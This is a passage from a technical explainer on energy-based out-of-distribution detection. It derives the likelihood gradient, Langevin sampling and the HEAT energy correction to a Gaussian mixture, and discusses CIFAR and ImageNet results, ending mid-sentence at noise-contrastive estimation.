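| ConvNeXtV2-B | Mahalanobis, unit length | 46.9 | 26.5 |
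| SwinV2-B | Logit energy | 47.8 | 50.9 |
| SwinV2-B | Mahalanobis, raw features | 81.4 | 41.5 |
| SwinV2-B | Mahalanobis, unit length | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| DeiT3-B16 | Logit energy | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| DeiT3-B16 | Mahalanobis, raw features | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| DeiT3-B16 | Mahalanobis, unit length | 62.8 | 42.0 |

On raw features, all three networks show the expected pattern, with the logit energy ahead on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, and the Mahalanobis score ahead on Textures. When the features are scaled to unit length, the Mahalanobis score leads on both datasets for ConvNeXtV2-B and DeiT3-B16, and the logit energy keeps its lead on SSB-hard only for SwinV2-B. On NINCO, the scaled Mahalanobis score has the lower FPR95 for all three networks. At least some of the apparent complementarity between the two scores on these networks therefore came from poorly prepared features.

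Poor preparation can't account for the CIFAR-10 results, because the Gaussian mixture there matches SSD, which uses unit-length features. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Lafon and colleagues again found that the better score depended on the OOD dataset. SSD+ had an FPR95 of 5.8% on Textures, against 52.4% for the logit energy, but 76.5% against 66.0% on Places. On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score beat the logit energy on all four OOD datasets they tried, with an average FPR95 of 19.5% against 22.4%. Both scores are worth measuring on a new backbone before choosing starting densities, since a second one may add little.

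## Training an energy-based model on features alone

A neural network E_θ(z), with weights θ and a single output, can learn the energy directly from the training features, without a starting density. By contrast, the Gaussian mixture fixes the shape of the density in advance, and the logit energy comes from a classifier whose training does not fully determine that energy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note that many distributions are simpler to represent with an energy function, but that inference takes much more computation. Training does too, because every update needs samples from the current model.

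### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood chooses θ to minimise the average over the training features of

−log p_θ(z) = E_θ(z) + log Z_θ.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of both terms with respect to θ, written ∇. Backpropagation gives ∇E_θ(z) directly, but Z_θ is an integral over the whole feature space. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, rewrite its derivative as follows:

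∇ log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) ∇ ∫ exp(−E_θ(z)) dz

= (1/Z_θ) ∫ exp(−E_θ(z)) · (−∇E_θ(z)) dz

= −∫ p_θ(z) ∇E_θ(z) dz

The first line differentiates the logarithm, the second applies the chain rule inside the integral, and the third uses the definition of p_θ. The result is minus the average of ∇E_θ under the model's own density, which random samples from the model can estimate. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

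(average of ∇E_θ over the data) − (average of ∇E_θ over samples from the model).

A step against this gradient lowers the energy at training features and raises it at the model's samples. The two effects cancel when the samples have the same distribution as the training features.

For example, the one-dimensional energy E_θ(z) = θz²/2 has a single weight, θ. Its density p_θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/θ, and ∇_θ E_θ(z) is z²/2. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 4, and training starts at θ = 1. The data average of z²/2 is 2 and the model average is 0.5, so the gradient of the loss is 1.5. Gradient descent lowers θ, which widens the bell curve, until θ reaches 0.25 and both averages equal 2.

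In practice, a program computes the average energy of the data minus the average energy of the samples, and treats the samples as fixed when it differentiates. Training needs both averages, because with only the first, the network could reduce the loss forever by lowering the energy everywhere. The difference is a poor measure of progress because it is zero both for a perfect model and for a network that gives every point the same energy.

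### Langevin sampling

There is no direct way to draw from p_θ, so training uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move a point by random steps until its distribution approaches the target. Langevin sampling uses the slope of the energy to choose these steps:

z_{k+1} = z_k − (η/2) ∇_z E_θ(z_k) + √η ξ_k

Here ∇_z is the gradient with respect to the feature vector, η is the step size, and ξ_k is fresh standard normal noise. The constant Z_θ doesn't depend on z, so it drops out of the gradient. As η goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity, the distribution of z_k approaches p_θ under some regularity conditions. An accept-or-reject test, called a Metropolis–Hastings step, can correct the error from a finite step size.

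For a standard normal distribution, with energy E(z) = z²/2, the update becomes z_{k+1} = (1 − η/2)z_k + √η ξ_k, and the long-run variance of z_k is 1/(1 − η/4) instead of the correct value of 1.

| Step size η | Long-run variance | Average position after 10 steps from z = 10 | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0025 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the small step size, the chain's long-run variance is nearly right, but after 200 steps the chain is still far from the target distribution. With the large step size, the effect of the starting point disappears within ten steps, but the samples are too spread out. At η = 4 or more, the chain never converges. Without the noise, every chain at either of the first two step sizes would converge to z = 0, so the noise is needed to spread the samples over the distribution.

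Many implementations set the step size a and noise scale s separately, using the update −a∇_z E + sξ. If such a chain ran to convergence with small steps, its samples would follow exp(−E/T), with temperature T = s²/(2a). *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) uses a = 500 and s = 0.05, which gives T = 0.0000025. The paper reports that a small step size forces the network to produce very steep energies, which destabilises training, while a very large one makes fine detail hard to learn. Dividing every energy by T leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect detection with a single model. But the raw scale of such an energy has little meaning, which matters when combining several energies into one score.

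### Where the chains start

Running each chain until it converges would be too expensive, so the main training methods differ in where a short chain begins. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training example and runs a fixed number of steps. If the model were already correct, the training data would be samples from it, and the steps would leave their distribution unchanged. Any systematic drift away from the data therefore indicates an error in the energy. Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models*, set out the objective, which is

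KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) − KL(p_t ‖ p_θ),

where p_t is the distribution of the data after t sampling steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. A valid sampling step never increases the mismatch with the model, so the difference is never negative.

Chains that start at the data mostly stay nearby. If the network gives low energy to a distant region that no chain reaches, training never raises the energy there. An OOD input whose features fall in that region will then look normal. This is a serious fault for OOD detection, though it may do little harm in image generation.

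Persistent contrastive divergence (2008) continues the chains from one update to the next. Each update changes the energy only slightly, so a chain can travel much further than its few steps per update would allow. Du and Mordatch extended this in 2019 with a replay buffer, a store of past samples that new chains start from. Lee, Gladstone and Du keep 16,000 samples, start a chain from one of them with probability 0.99 and from noise otherwise, and run 40 steps. Once the buffer has settled, a sample has gone through 100 rounds on average, or 4,000 steps. However, most of those steps used older versions of the energy, so the samples lag behind the current energy if the weights change quickly.

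Short-run sampling starts new chains from noise at every training update and runs them for a fixed number of steps. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) showed that this works well for generation. The paper treats the fixed-step sampler as the generator and discards the learned energy-based model, which is a reason to be cautious about using that energy as an OOD score. Training only makes the energy move noise to the data within that many steps. The energy can do this without being lowest where the data are densest, so good samples don't show that the model's density is accurate.

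Song and Kingma point out that any truncated chain biases the gradient, because the samples come from the sampler's distribution instead of p_θ. Du, Li and colleagues reduce this bias with an extra loss term whose gradient is computed through the sampling steps. This term favours samples that have low energy and differ from one another.

### Non-mixing

A sampler mixes if it visits all high-density regions in the right proportions. Langevin chains mix badly when the data form separate clusters, because they have to cross the sparse region in between. For example, if two equally common clusters in one dimension are bell curves of variance 1 centred at −5 and 5, the density halfway between them is about 1/134,000 of the density at either centre, so a chain with small steps will hardly ever cross. The share of chains in each cluster then depends on where they started and hardly at all on the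 energy.

This damages the energy even if it was correct to begin with. Suppose the left cluster contains half the data, but 80% of the chains end up there. Let b be a constant that the network can add to the energy throughout that cluster. The gradient with respect to b is the data's share minus the samples' share, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so training raises b. If the sampler mixed, fewer chains would end up in the left cluster as b rose, and b would settle once the shares matched. Because it doesn't mix, 80% of the chains still end up there, and b rises until something else stops it. Ordinary inputs from the left cluster then have higher energies than equally ordinary inputs from the right, so an OOD detector that applies one threshold to both is more likely to flag them.

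Lafon, Rambour and Thome demonstrated the problem on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset of nine cross-shaped clusters in a 3 × 3 grid. They compared an energy-based model trained with Langevin sampling, a Gaussian mixture, and the mixture with a learned correction. The energy-based model had trouble covering all nine clusters, while the other two recovered every one. They only plotted the energy and did not measure how much of the data the energy-based model missed.

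The mixture has an advantage on this task because it has one Gaussian centred on each cluster, so it covers all of them, whatever their shape. On image features, it has the same advantage because the class labels show which features belong together. An energy-based model trained on features alone has to find the clusters through sampling. This is likely to be harder on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

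### How well it worked on classifier features

Lafon, Rambour and Thome tested this on the unit-length features of their ResNet-34. They removed the Gaussian mixture from their model and started the chains from standard normal noise. The next table gives FPR95, with average AUROC in the last column. The near- and far-OOD groups are the same as in section 1, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-100 is the ID data.

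| ID data | Score | Near-OOD | LSUN and Places | Far-OOD | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian mixture | 51.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 35.1 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy-based model alone | 44.5 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrected mixture | 47.5 | 41.0 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian mixture | 84.2 | 86.2 | 28.3 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy-based model alone | 80.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
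| CIFAR-100 | Corrected mixture | 82.9 | 85.2 | 27.0 | 65.0 | 81.9 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the energy-based model alone had the lowest average FPR95, at 31.3% against 32.4% for the corrected mixture. The corrected mixture had a slightly better AUROC. Both differences are too small to mean much without repeated runs, which the paper does not report. Still, the results show that a learned energy can compete with a fitted Gaussian mixture on good features. The energy-based model was also clearly better than the uncorrected mixture, except on far-OOD data.

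On CIFAR-100, the energy-based model did worse than the corrected mixture, averaging 76.4% against 65.0%, and the whole gap came from far-OOD data. The energy-based model accepted 73.7% of the Textures images, compared with 36.6% for the plain mixture and 62.4% for the logit energy. Lafon, Rambour and Thome read this as confirmation of the grid experiment. Lafon and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023. The energy-based model's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 79.5%, against 81.3% for the mixture, and it again lost on far-OOD data. They suggest a different cause, that the energy-based model may overfit far from the training data.

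The second explanation seems to fit better, since low energies in regions that the chains rarely visited would explain why the failures are concentrated on far-OOD inputs. If non-mixing had mainly given some clusters wrongly high energies, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would have to rise, and near-OOD detection should suffer too, but near-OOD FPR95 was slightly lower than the mixture's. The two causes can also occur together, and the ablation can't separate them. Poor tuning is another possibility, since both datasets used the same settings.

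### Settings and cost

The network had four hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 3.7 million weights. It was trained for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00005. Each chain ran for 200 Langevin steps, compared with 20 for the correction, and the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.001 over the chain.

The chains started far from the data. Standard normal noise in 512 dimensions has a length of about √512 ≈ 23, while every scaled feature has length 1. The 200 step sizes add up to only 1.1, so the energy needs an average slope of around 20 along the path for a chain to reach the data. The network has to learn the energy along this path, even though detection never uses it at most of these points because test features also have length 1.

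Lafon, Rambour and Thome give no training times, but the computation is easy to estimate. Lee, Gladstone and Du count a Langevin step as two forward passes, and a parameter update as about three for each data example and three for each sample. With one chain per training feature, a 200-step chain and its update therefore take about 406 forward passes, and a 20-step chain and its update take about 46. Over 20 epochs of 50,000 features, training with the longer chain takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. That is minutes of work for a modern GPU, although the steps must run one after another and may use it inefficiently. Tuning the sampler and repeating failed runs probably takes more computation than any single run.

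### Signs of a failing run

The energies may grow without limit, because adding a constant to all of them changes neither the density nor the likelihood. The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared energies of data and samples, with a weight of 0.1 in Lafon, Rambour and Thome's experiment and 1 in Lee, Gladstone and Du's. If the energies of data and samples drift together, the problem is mostly numerical. A widening gap between their averages is more serious, because a well-fitted model gives both the same average. Such a gap suggests that the chains no longer reach the regions where the network assigns low energy.

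A model can generate poor samples even when a large gap suggests that it separates real from false inputs. Zemouri (2026), in *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, tested this with energy-based models of handwritten digits, choosing a saved version of each model by each of four criteria. Versions with the largest gap tended to produce less varied digits, and several showed clear signs of mode collapse, in which a model generates only part of the variety in its data. Their Fréchet distance, which measures the mismatch between generated and real images, ranged from 8,790 to 20,593, compared with 2,834 to 4,589 for versions chosen to minimise it.

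Samples can also drift away from the data. This is visible in images, but feature vectors need numerical checks. Useful checks include the length of the samples, their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the share of samples nearest to each class, which should be near 10% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Another is to run the chains for longer than in training. If the samples already followed the model's density, their distribution would not change. When Lee, Gladstone and Du went from 40 steps to 80, the share of generated images that resembled real ones rose from 65% to 81%, but the share of real images that the generated ones covered fell from 65% to 51%. So even this well-trained model's 40-step samples did not follow the density that its energy defines.

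The last sign is that scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Zemouri trained 13 models and lists the best AUROC during training for nine of them, which ranged from 96.5% to 98.4%. FPR95, given for three, ranged from 1.2% to 15.8%. Picking the best point in training by its OOD score requires OOD data, so a post-hoc detector might not reach these figures. Zemouri links low energies in the replay buffer to good detection, but the run with the lowest energies had the second-worst AUROC of the nine, so low energies don't seem to predict good detection reliably.

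On classifier features, the only hint of such variation is a difference between the 2022 and 2023 experiments. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the energy-based model's AUROC rose from 72.6% to 74.8%, while the Gaussian mixture scored 73.6% both times. The change may come from the seed or from different settings. Because it reverses which model scores higher on this pair, a fair comparison needs several runs of the energy-based model.

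### Energy-based training in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, training by contrast with the model's own samples had worked mainly on small images. Lee, Gladstone and Du scaled it to ImageNet at 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 pixels. Their largest model is a transformer with 609 million weights that adds up energies from several of its layers. It works on images compressed by an autoencoder, a network that reduces each 256 × 256 image to 4,096 numbers and can reconstruct the image from them. Lee, Gladstone and Du attribute much of the improvement to an added loss that aligns the transformer's internal representation of real images with DINOv2 features. In a smaller version of the model, this loss cut the Fréchet distance from 42.8 to 19.9. Training the largest model at the lower resolution took about six days on four H200 GPUs and nearly 50,000 times the operations estimated for the CIFAR feature model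 above.

They also used the energy directly as an OOD score, with ImageNet as the ID data. The next table compares its AUROC with those of DiT, a diffusion model, and SSD+, a Gaussian score on ResNet-50 features. Lafon and colleagues measured the SSD+ results on the same four OOD datasets.

| OOD dataset | Transformer energy | DiT | SSD+ on ResNet-50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
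| Textures | 68.7 | 43.9 | 98.8 |
| Places | 63.6 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| SUN (scenes) | 64.0 | 50.5 | 83.9 |
| Average | 71.7 | 59.8 | 88.0 |

The transformer energy beat the diffusion model on average, though not on Places. The DiT score is a modest baseline because it uses a single denoising error at one noise level. A Gaussian fitted to the features of an older classifier did far better than either. The results come from separate evaluations in two papers, but small differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. An energy that generates convincing images can still be a weak OOD detector, like the pixel-based densities in section 1.

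Zemouri's method tries to make sampling more reliable. It runs some Langevin steps, passes the sample through an autoencoder to move it closer to the images the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct, and then runs more Langevin steps. The autoencoder trains alongside the energy-based model, using that model's samples. Most of the improvement in generated images came from the autoencoder rather than the final Langevin steps. The experiments use only MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the paper does not name the OOD data behind its detection results, so it is hard to tell how difficult that test was.

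Other recent methods avoid much of the sampling. Lee, Gladstone and Du describe Equilibrium Matching (2025), which learns the slope of an energy by regression, and Energy Matching (2025), which combines contrastive training with an objective that transports noise to data. A detector needs the energy itself as a single number, but the versions of Equilibrium Matching that output one had Fréchet distances above 73 in the small configuration tested, far worse than the version that learns only the slope. Older alternatives include noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a classifier to separate data from noise, and score matching, which is closely related to diffusion models.

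Both 2026 papers train on images, Zemouri on pixels and Lee, Gladstone and Du on compressed images. Applying replay buffers and the extra sampling loss to the 512 coordinates of a ResNet-34 would take little compute, but neither paper tests this. The 2022 and 2023 experiments therefore remain the more direct evidence on classifier features, and they give little reason to prefer an energy-based model trained alone when there are many classes or when far-OOD inputs matter.

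## Training an energy correction on top of a starting density

An energy correction keeps a simple density, such as the Gaussian mixture, and trains a neural network to adjust it. This is the central idea of HEAT. If q(z) is the starting density and E_θ(z) is the network's output, the hybrid density is

h(z) = q(z) · exp(−E_θ(z)) / Z_θ,

where Z_θ makes h integrate to one. Write E_q(z) for −log q(z). The hybrid energy is then

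E_h(z) = E_q(z) + E_θ(z),

and the detector flags inputs for which this sum is high. A positive correction makes a point look more unusual than it does under q, and a negative correction makes it look more normal. A network with the same output everywhere leaves the ranking by q as it was, so training can start from a detector that already works.

A flexible enough correction can turn q into the data density p if q is above zero wherever p is. The required correction is log q(z) − log p(z), up to a constant. Lafon, Rambour and Thome chose a Gaussian mixture for q because it covers every class and its density falls with distance from the training data. The network then has to learn only how the real clusters differ from Gaussians, whereas an energy-based model trained alone has to learn the whole density.

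### A four-cell example

Suppose the feature space has only four cells, so a density is a list of four probabilities and the correction is a list of four numbers. The starting density gives the first two cells equal probability, but the data fall in the first cell three times as often as in the second.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting density q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
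| Data density p | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ideal correction, log(q/p) | −0.405 | +0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction after one gradient step | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid density after one gradient step | 0.481 | 0.322 | 0.148 | 0.049 |

The likelihood gradient from section 3 gives the slope of the loss with respect to a cell's energy as the cell's share of the data minus its share of the model's samples. The correction starts at zero, so the samples first follow q, and the slopes are 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 for cell 1 and −0.2 for cell 2. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these slopes from the energies, which raises the hybrid density in cell 1 from 0.40 to 0.481, about 40% of the way to the correct 0.60.

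Further steps bring the correction to (−0.477, +0.621, −0.072, −0.072). This is the ideal correction minus 0.072 in every cell. Dividing by Z_θ cancels this constant, so the hybrid density equals p.

If a fifth cell contains no training data and no sample ever reaches it, both shares are zero, so the slope is zero and the correction there stays at its initial value. Whether the detector flags an input in that cell depends on q. Most of the volume of a real feature space is like this, including many places where far-OOD inputs fall. HEAT relies on the Gaussian mixture to give those places a high energy.

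This is more complicated with a neural network, because its outputs at different points share the same weights. Training near the data therefore also changes the correction in places where no data points or samples constrain it. On a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a cross, Lafon, Rambour and Thome's learned energy changed sharply near the data and more smoothly further away, as they wanted. It is harder to know whether the same holds in 512 dimensions.

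### The training loop

HEAT repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Take a batch of ID training features.
2. Draw starting points for the chains from q. For the Gaussian mixture, this means picking a class c with probability π_c and drawing a point from the Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance S.
3. Move each point by a fixed number of Langevin steps on the hybrid energy, z ← z − α_t ∇_z(E_q + E_θ)(z) + s_t ε, where α_t is the step size, s_t is the noise scale and ε is fresh standard normal noise.
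4. Treat the resulting points as fixed samples.
5. Compute the loss, which is the average of E_θ over the training features minus its average over the samples, plus a penalty on the squared values of E_θ.
6. Change the network's weights θ by one step of the Adam optimiser.

The backbone and the starting density stay the same throughout. To score a test input, the detector adds the network's output to the starting energy, without any sampling.

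The loss includes E_θ but omits E_q, whose gradient with respect to θ is zero. But the chains must sample using the sum E_θ + E_q, as Lafon, Rambour and Thome stress. If they used E_θ alone, training would converge when exp(−E_θ) alone was proportional to p. Adding E_q at test time would then give a density proportional to p · q, which gives too much weight to common regions. In the four-cell example, that density is (0.70, 0.23, 0.07, 0.01), so the detector would score cells 3 and 4 as far rarer than they are.

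Starting the chains from q also avoids much of the mixing problem from section 3. The mixture places the right share of starting points in each class, so chains don't need to cross the sparse regions between clusters. Another reason, given by Lafon, Rambour and Thome, is that the correction should refine the starting density only where that density is high.

*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes a similar sampler used in other energy-based methods. It draws a point from an auxiliary generator and then improves it with a few Langevin steps, a process the book calls sample revision. The generator has hidden variables, which the Langevin steps revise along with the data point. HEAT's sampler is simpler because a Gaussian mixture has no hidden variables to revise and can be sampled exactly.

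The logit energy is less convenient as a starting density because it has no simple sampling formula and, as section 2 explained, does not define a proper density on an unbounded space. Its chains have to start from another distribution, such as the Gaussian mixture. They also have to be short, since a long chain could drift indefinitely towards larger logits.

### Settings and how far the chains move

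Lafon, Rambour and Thome used the same network for the correction as for the energy-based model they trained alone, but with different training settings.

| Setting | Correction | Energy-based model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chains | Gaussian mixture | Standard normal noise |
| Langevin steps | 20 | 200 |
| Step size, first to last | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ |
| Noise scale, first to last | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ |
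| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Penalty weight λ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | 1,000, on the mixture's energy | 0.01, on the network's energy |

Lafon, Rambour and Thome trained both models for 20 epochs. They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the network's inputs to stabilise training.

With these settings, the energy barely moves the correction's chains. The 20 step sizes add up to about 0.000011, so even if the hybrid energy had a slope of 1,000 along the whole path, a chain would move only 0.011 downhill, while the features have length 1. If the noise scale is the standard deviation in each coordinate, the noise moves a 512-dimensional point farther, by about 0.06 in total. Grathwohl and colleagues also used 20 Langevin steps on images, but with a step size of 1 and a noise scale of 0.01, so a slope of 1 can move one of their chains by up to 20.

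The samples in the 2022 experiment were therefore close to draws from the Gaussian mixture with a little noise added. This makes training stable, but it also means that the network learned the correction mostly by contrasting real features with the starting density, and very little from its own mistakes. If it had given low energy to a region slightly outside the mixture, the chains would probably not have reached it.

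Samples drawn from the mixture generally don't have length 1, as real scaled features do (section 2), and the paper describes no step that rescales them. The network can therefore learn to recognise samples partly by their length, which doesn't help OOD detection because test features also have length 1. The gains below show that the network learned more than this, but scaling the samples to unit length before the update would remove the shortcut and seems worth trying.

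Short chains also reduce the computation needed for training, to about a ninth of what the energy-based model alone needs by the estimate in section 3. Sampling remains a bottleneck in more complex models. *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2025) studies models that use an energy function as the prior over hidden variables. Each training update can require a sampling loop for the prior, the posterior or both, which is slow, and the paper's main motivation is to avoid this. It replaces the nested loops with a group of particles that move while the parameters change. HEAT has no hidden variables and needs only one sampling loop.

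### The penalty on the correction

Without a penalty, the correction could grow until it dominated the starting energy, and the detector would lose the mixture's good behaviour far from the data. Lafon, Rambour and Thome add a squared penalty to prevent this, and report that it also stabilises training. With the penalty, the loss is

L = A_data(E_θ) − A_samples(E_θ) + λ [A_data(E_θ²) + A_samples(E_θ²)],

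where A_data and A_samples are averages over the training features and the samples.

The HEAT papers do not say how large the correction can become, but the loss implies a limit. Hold the samples fixed, as the update does, and let h be their density. The loss is then an integral over z, and the contribution of a single point is

(p − h) E + λ (p + h) E²,

where E is the correction at that point. If the network is flexible enough to choose E separately at each point, the minimum is where the derivative with respect to E is zero:

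(p − h) + 2λ (p + h) E = 0

E = (h − p) / (2λ (p + h)).

Since p and h are densities, (h − p)/(p + h) lies between −1 and 1. The correction therefore lies between −1/(2λ) and 1/(2λ). At λ = 10, the correction is at most 0.05 in either direction.

In the four-cell example, λ = 10 gives a correction of about −0.010 in cell 1 and +0.016 in cell 2. The ideal values were −0.405 and +0.693, so the penalty shrinks them by a factor of about forty. This factor is 4λ when h and p are close and larger when they are far apart, because the ideal correction has no limit but the penalised one does.

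This calculation assumes that the loss sums the two penalty averages. The training algorithm in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019), which the HEAT papers cite for their training, sums them. An implementation that averages them would have a limit of 1/λ, or 0.1 at λ = 10. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the minimum, and a small learning rate may prevent that. With batches of 1,024 features, 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 are about 980 updates. At a learning rate of 0.000005, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.005 at most in total.

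The penalty also limits the correction directly only where there are data or samples, so the loss doesn't guarantee that the correction stays small on far-OOD inputs.

### Why the mixture needs a temperature

A correction of at most 0.05 would make almost no difference to the Gaussian mixture's raw energy. For Gaussian features with 512 dimensions, that energy has a standard deviation of about 16 on ID data, so the correction could reorder only inputs with nearly equal energies.

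The temperature of 1,000 makes the two terms comparable. Dividing the mixture's energy by 1,000 reduces its standard deviation from 16 to 0.016, so a correction of 0.05 is now about three standard deviations. Equivalently, one can leave the mixture's energy alone and multiply the correction by 1,000. The correction can then add or subtract up to 500/λ:

| Penalty weight λ | Largest correction, in units of the mixture's raw energy |
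|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 |

At λ = 1, the correction can outweigh the mixture almost everywhere near the data, while at λ = 100 it can change the energy by only a third of a standard deviation. These comparisons are rough because real features vary more than Gaussian ones, but they show that λ and the temperature should be chosen together.

Lafon and colleagues varied λ with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The correction improved on the mixture over a wide range of values and worked best near 10. When λ was very high, the results moved back towards those of the uncorrected mixture. Detection was poor when λ was too low, because the correction overrode the starting density. Both effects are expected given the limit of 500/λ.

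The sweep compared the values on OOD test data, which a user without OOD examples can't do. One alternative is to compute the standard deviation of the rescaled starting energy on held-out ID features and choose λ so that 1/(2λ) is a few times that value. The calculation has to be repeated for each starting density. In Liu and colleagues' example from section 1, the logit energies of the two photographs differed by about 4. A correction limited to 0.05 would hardly affect such a score, so the logit energy needs a weaker penalty or its own temperature.

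The temperature also weakens the claim that the hybrid energy is a log density. Dividing the energy of a Gaussian by 1,000 gives another Gaussian that is √1000 ≈ 32 times as wide. Chains that follow this rescaled energy until they converge will spread far beyond the data unless the correction prevents it. The short chains stop before this happens. For small differences between p and h, the penalty divides the ideal correction by 40 and the temperature multiplies it by 1,000 relative to the mixture, so the correction has 25 times the weight in the sum that it should have in a log density. The sum can still be a good OOD score, but its success as a score is weak evidence that the density is accurate.

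### What the correction gained

Lafon and colleagues' correction reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets in each of these three cases:

| ID data | Starting density | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian mixture | 35.1 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit energy | 32.6 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian mixture | 66.2 | 64.9 |

These results are for single corrected energies, whereas HEAT's main results come from combining several (section 6). On CIFAR-10, the correction removes about a tenth of the mixture's errors. On CIFAR-100, the gain is only 1.3 points, and the corrected detector still accepts nearly two thirds of the OOD images.

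The 2022 experiment had similar averages after correction, and its results for each dataset show which ones accounted for the gains. Each cell gives the mixture's FPR95 before and after correction.

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 52.6 → 50.0 | 85.6 → 85.0 |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 50.9 → 45.0 | 82.7 → 80.8 |
| LSUN | 47.1 → 40.7 | 87.8 → 86.9 |
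| Places | 46.4 → 41.4 | 84.6 → 83.4 |
| Textures (far) | 13.1 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 35.6 |
| SVHN (far) | 0.9 → 1.1 | 19.9 → 18.3 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the largest gains are on TinyImageNet and the two scene datasets, where the Gaussian mixture was weak. This is encouraging because the correction was meant to help with inputs close to the training data. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-100, which is probably the hardest of the six datasets for this classifier.

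On Textures, the correction made the CIFAR-10 detector worse. AUROC also fell, from 97.8% to 97.2%, so a change in the threshold is not the only cause. In 2023, Lafon and colleagues also found that their corrected mixture did slightly worse on Textures than the uncorrected one. A plausible reason is that texture images have features in regions that neither the data nor the chains reach, so the correction is untrained there. The mixture already gave most of these images a high energy, and adding an untrained correction can only disturb that ranking. The loss is small compared with the gains elsewhere, but a user who mainly expects far-OOD inputs may be better off with the plain mixture.

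All of these differences come from one family of ResNet-34 classifiers. Most changes on CIFAR-100 are between one and two points, so another random seed could plausibly reverse some of them.

### Comparison with an energy-based model trained alone

As section 3 showed, starting from the mixture made little difference to the average on CIFAR-10 but helped on CIFAR-100. Lafon, Rambour and Thome's results for each OOD dataset show where the CIFAR-100 advantage came from:

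| OOD dataset, with CIFAR-100 as ID | Energy-based model alone, AUROC | Corrected mixture, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| LSUN | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Places | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Textures (far) | 84.8 | 92.6 |
| SVHN (far) | 90.4 | 96.6 |
| Average of six | 78.9 | 81.9 |

Textures and SVHN account for almost four fifths of the difference. The uncorrected mixture already scored 92.4% on Textures and 96.4% on SVHN, so nearly all of the corrected model's advantage on these datasets comes from the mixture, not the correction.

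The starting density therefore helps mainly when the energy-based model trains poorly, by preventing large errors on far-OOD inputs. It adds little when the model trains well, as on CIFAR-10.

### Training with less data

The protection that the starting density provides matters more when training data are scarce. Lafon and colleagues trained their detectors on random fractions of CIFAR-100. With 10% of the data, the energy-based model alone lost about ten points of AUROC compared with training on the full dataset, while the Gaussian mixture alone lost 0.3 points. The corrected mixture was about as stable as the Gaussian mixture and slightly better at every fraction they tested.

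The penalty probably contributes to this stability. A network with 3.7 million weights can memorise 5,000 features, giving each one a low energy and everything around it a high one. A model trained alone would then score held-out ID inputs as unusual. In the hybrid model, the penalty limits how much memorising can change the score near the data, and the mixture still determines most of the ranking. The experiment did not vary λ together with the amount of data, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting density.

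These fractions apply only to the detector. The backbone had learned from all of CIFAR-100, so the test shows how the detector behaves when it is fitted on few features, for example because storage or compute is limited. It provides little evidence about a classifier trained on few images.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

A correction can also be learned without Langevin chains, with noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen developed for unnormalised models. This method trains a network as a classifier, using cross-entropy loss, to distinguish the training features, labelled 1, from an equal number of samples from q, labelled 0.

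At a point z, the best possible classifier gives the probability

D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

that z is a training feature. The logit of this probability is

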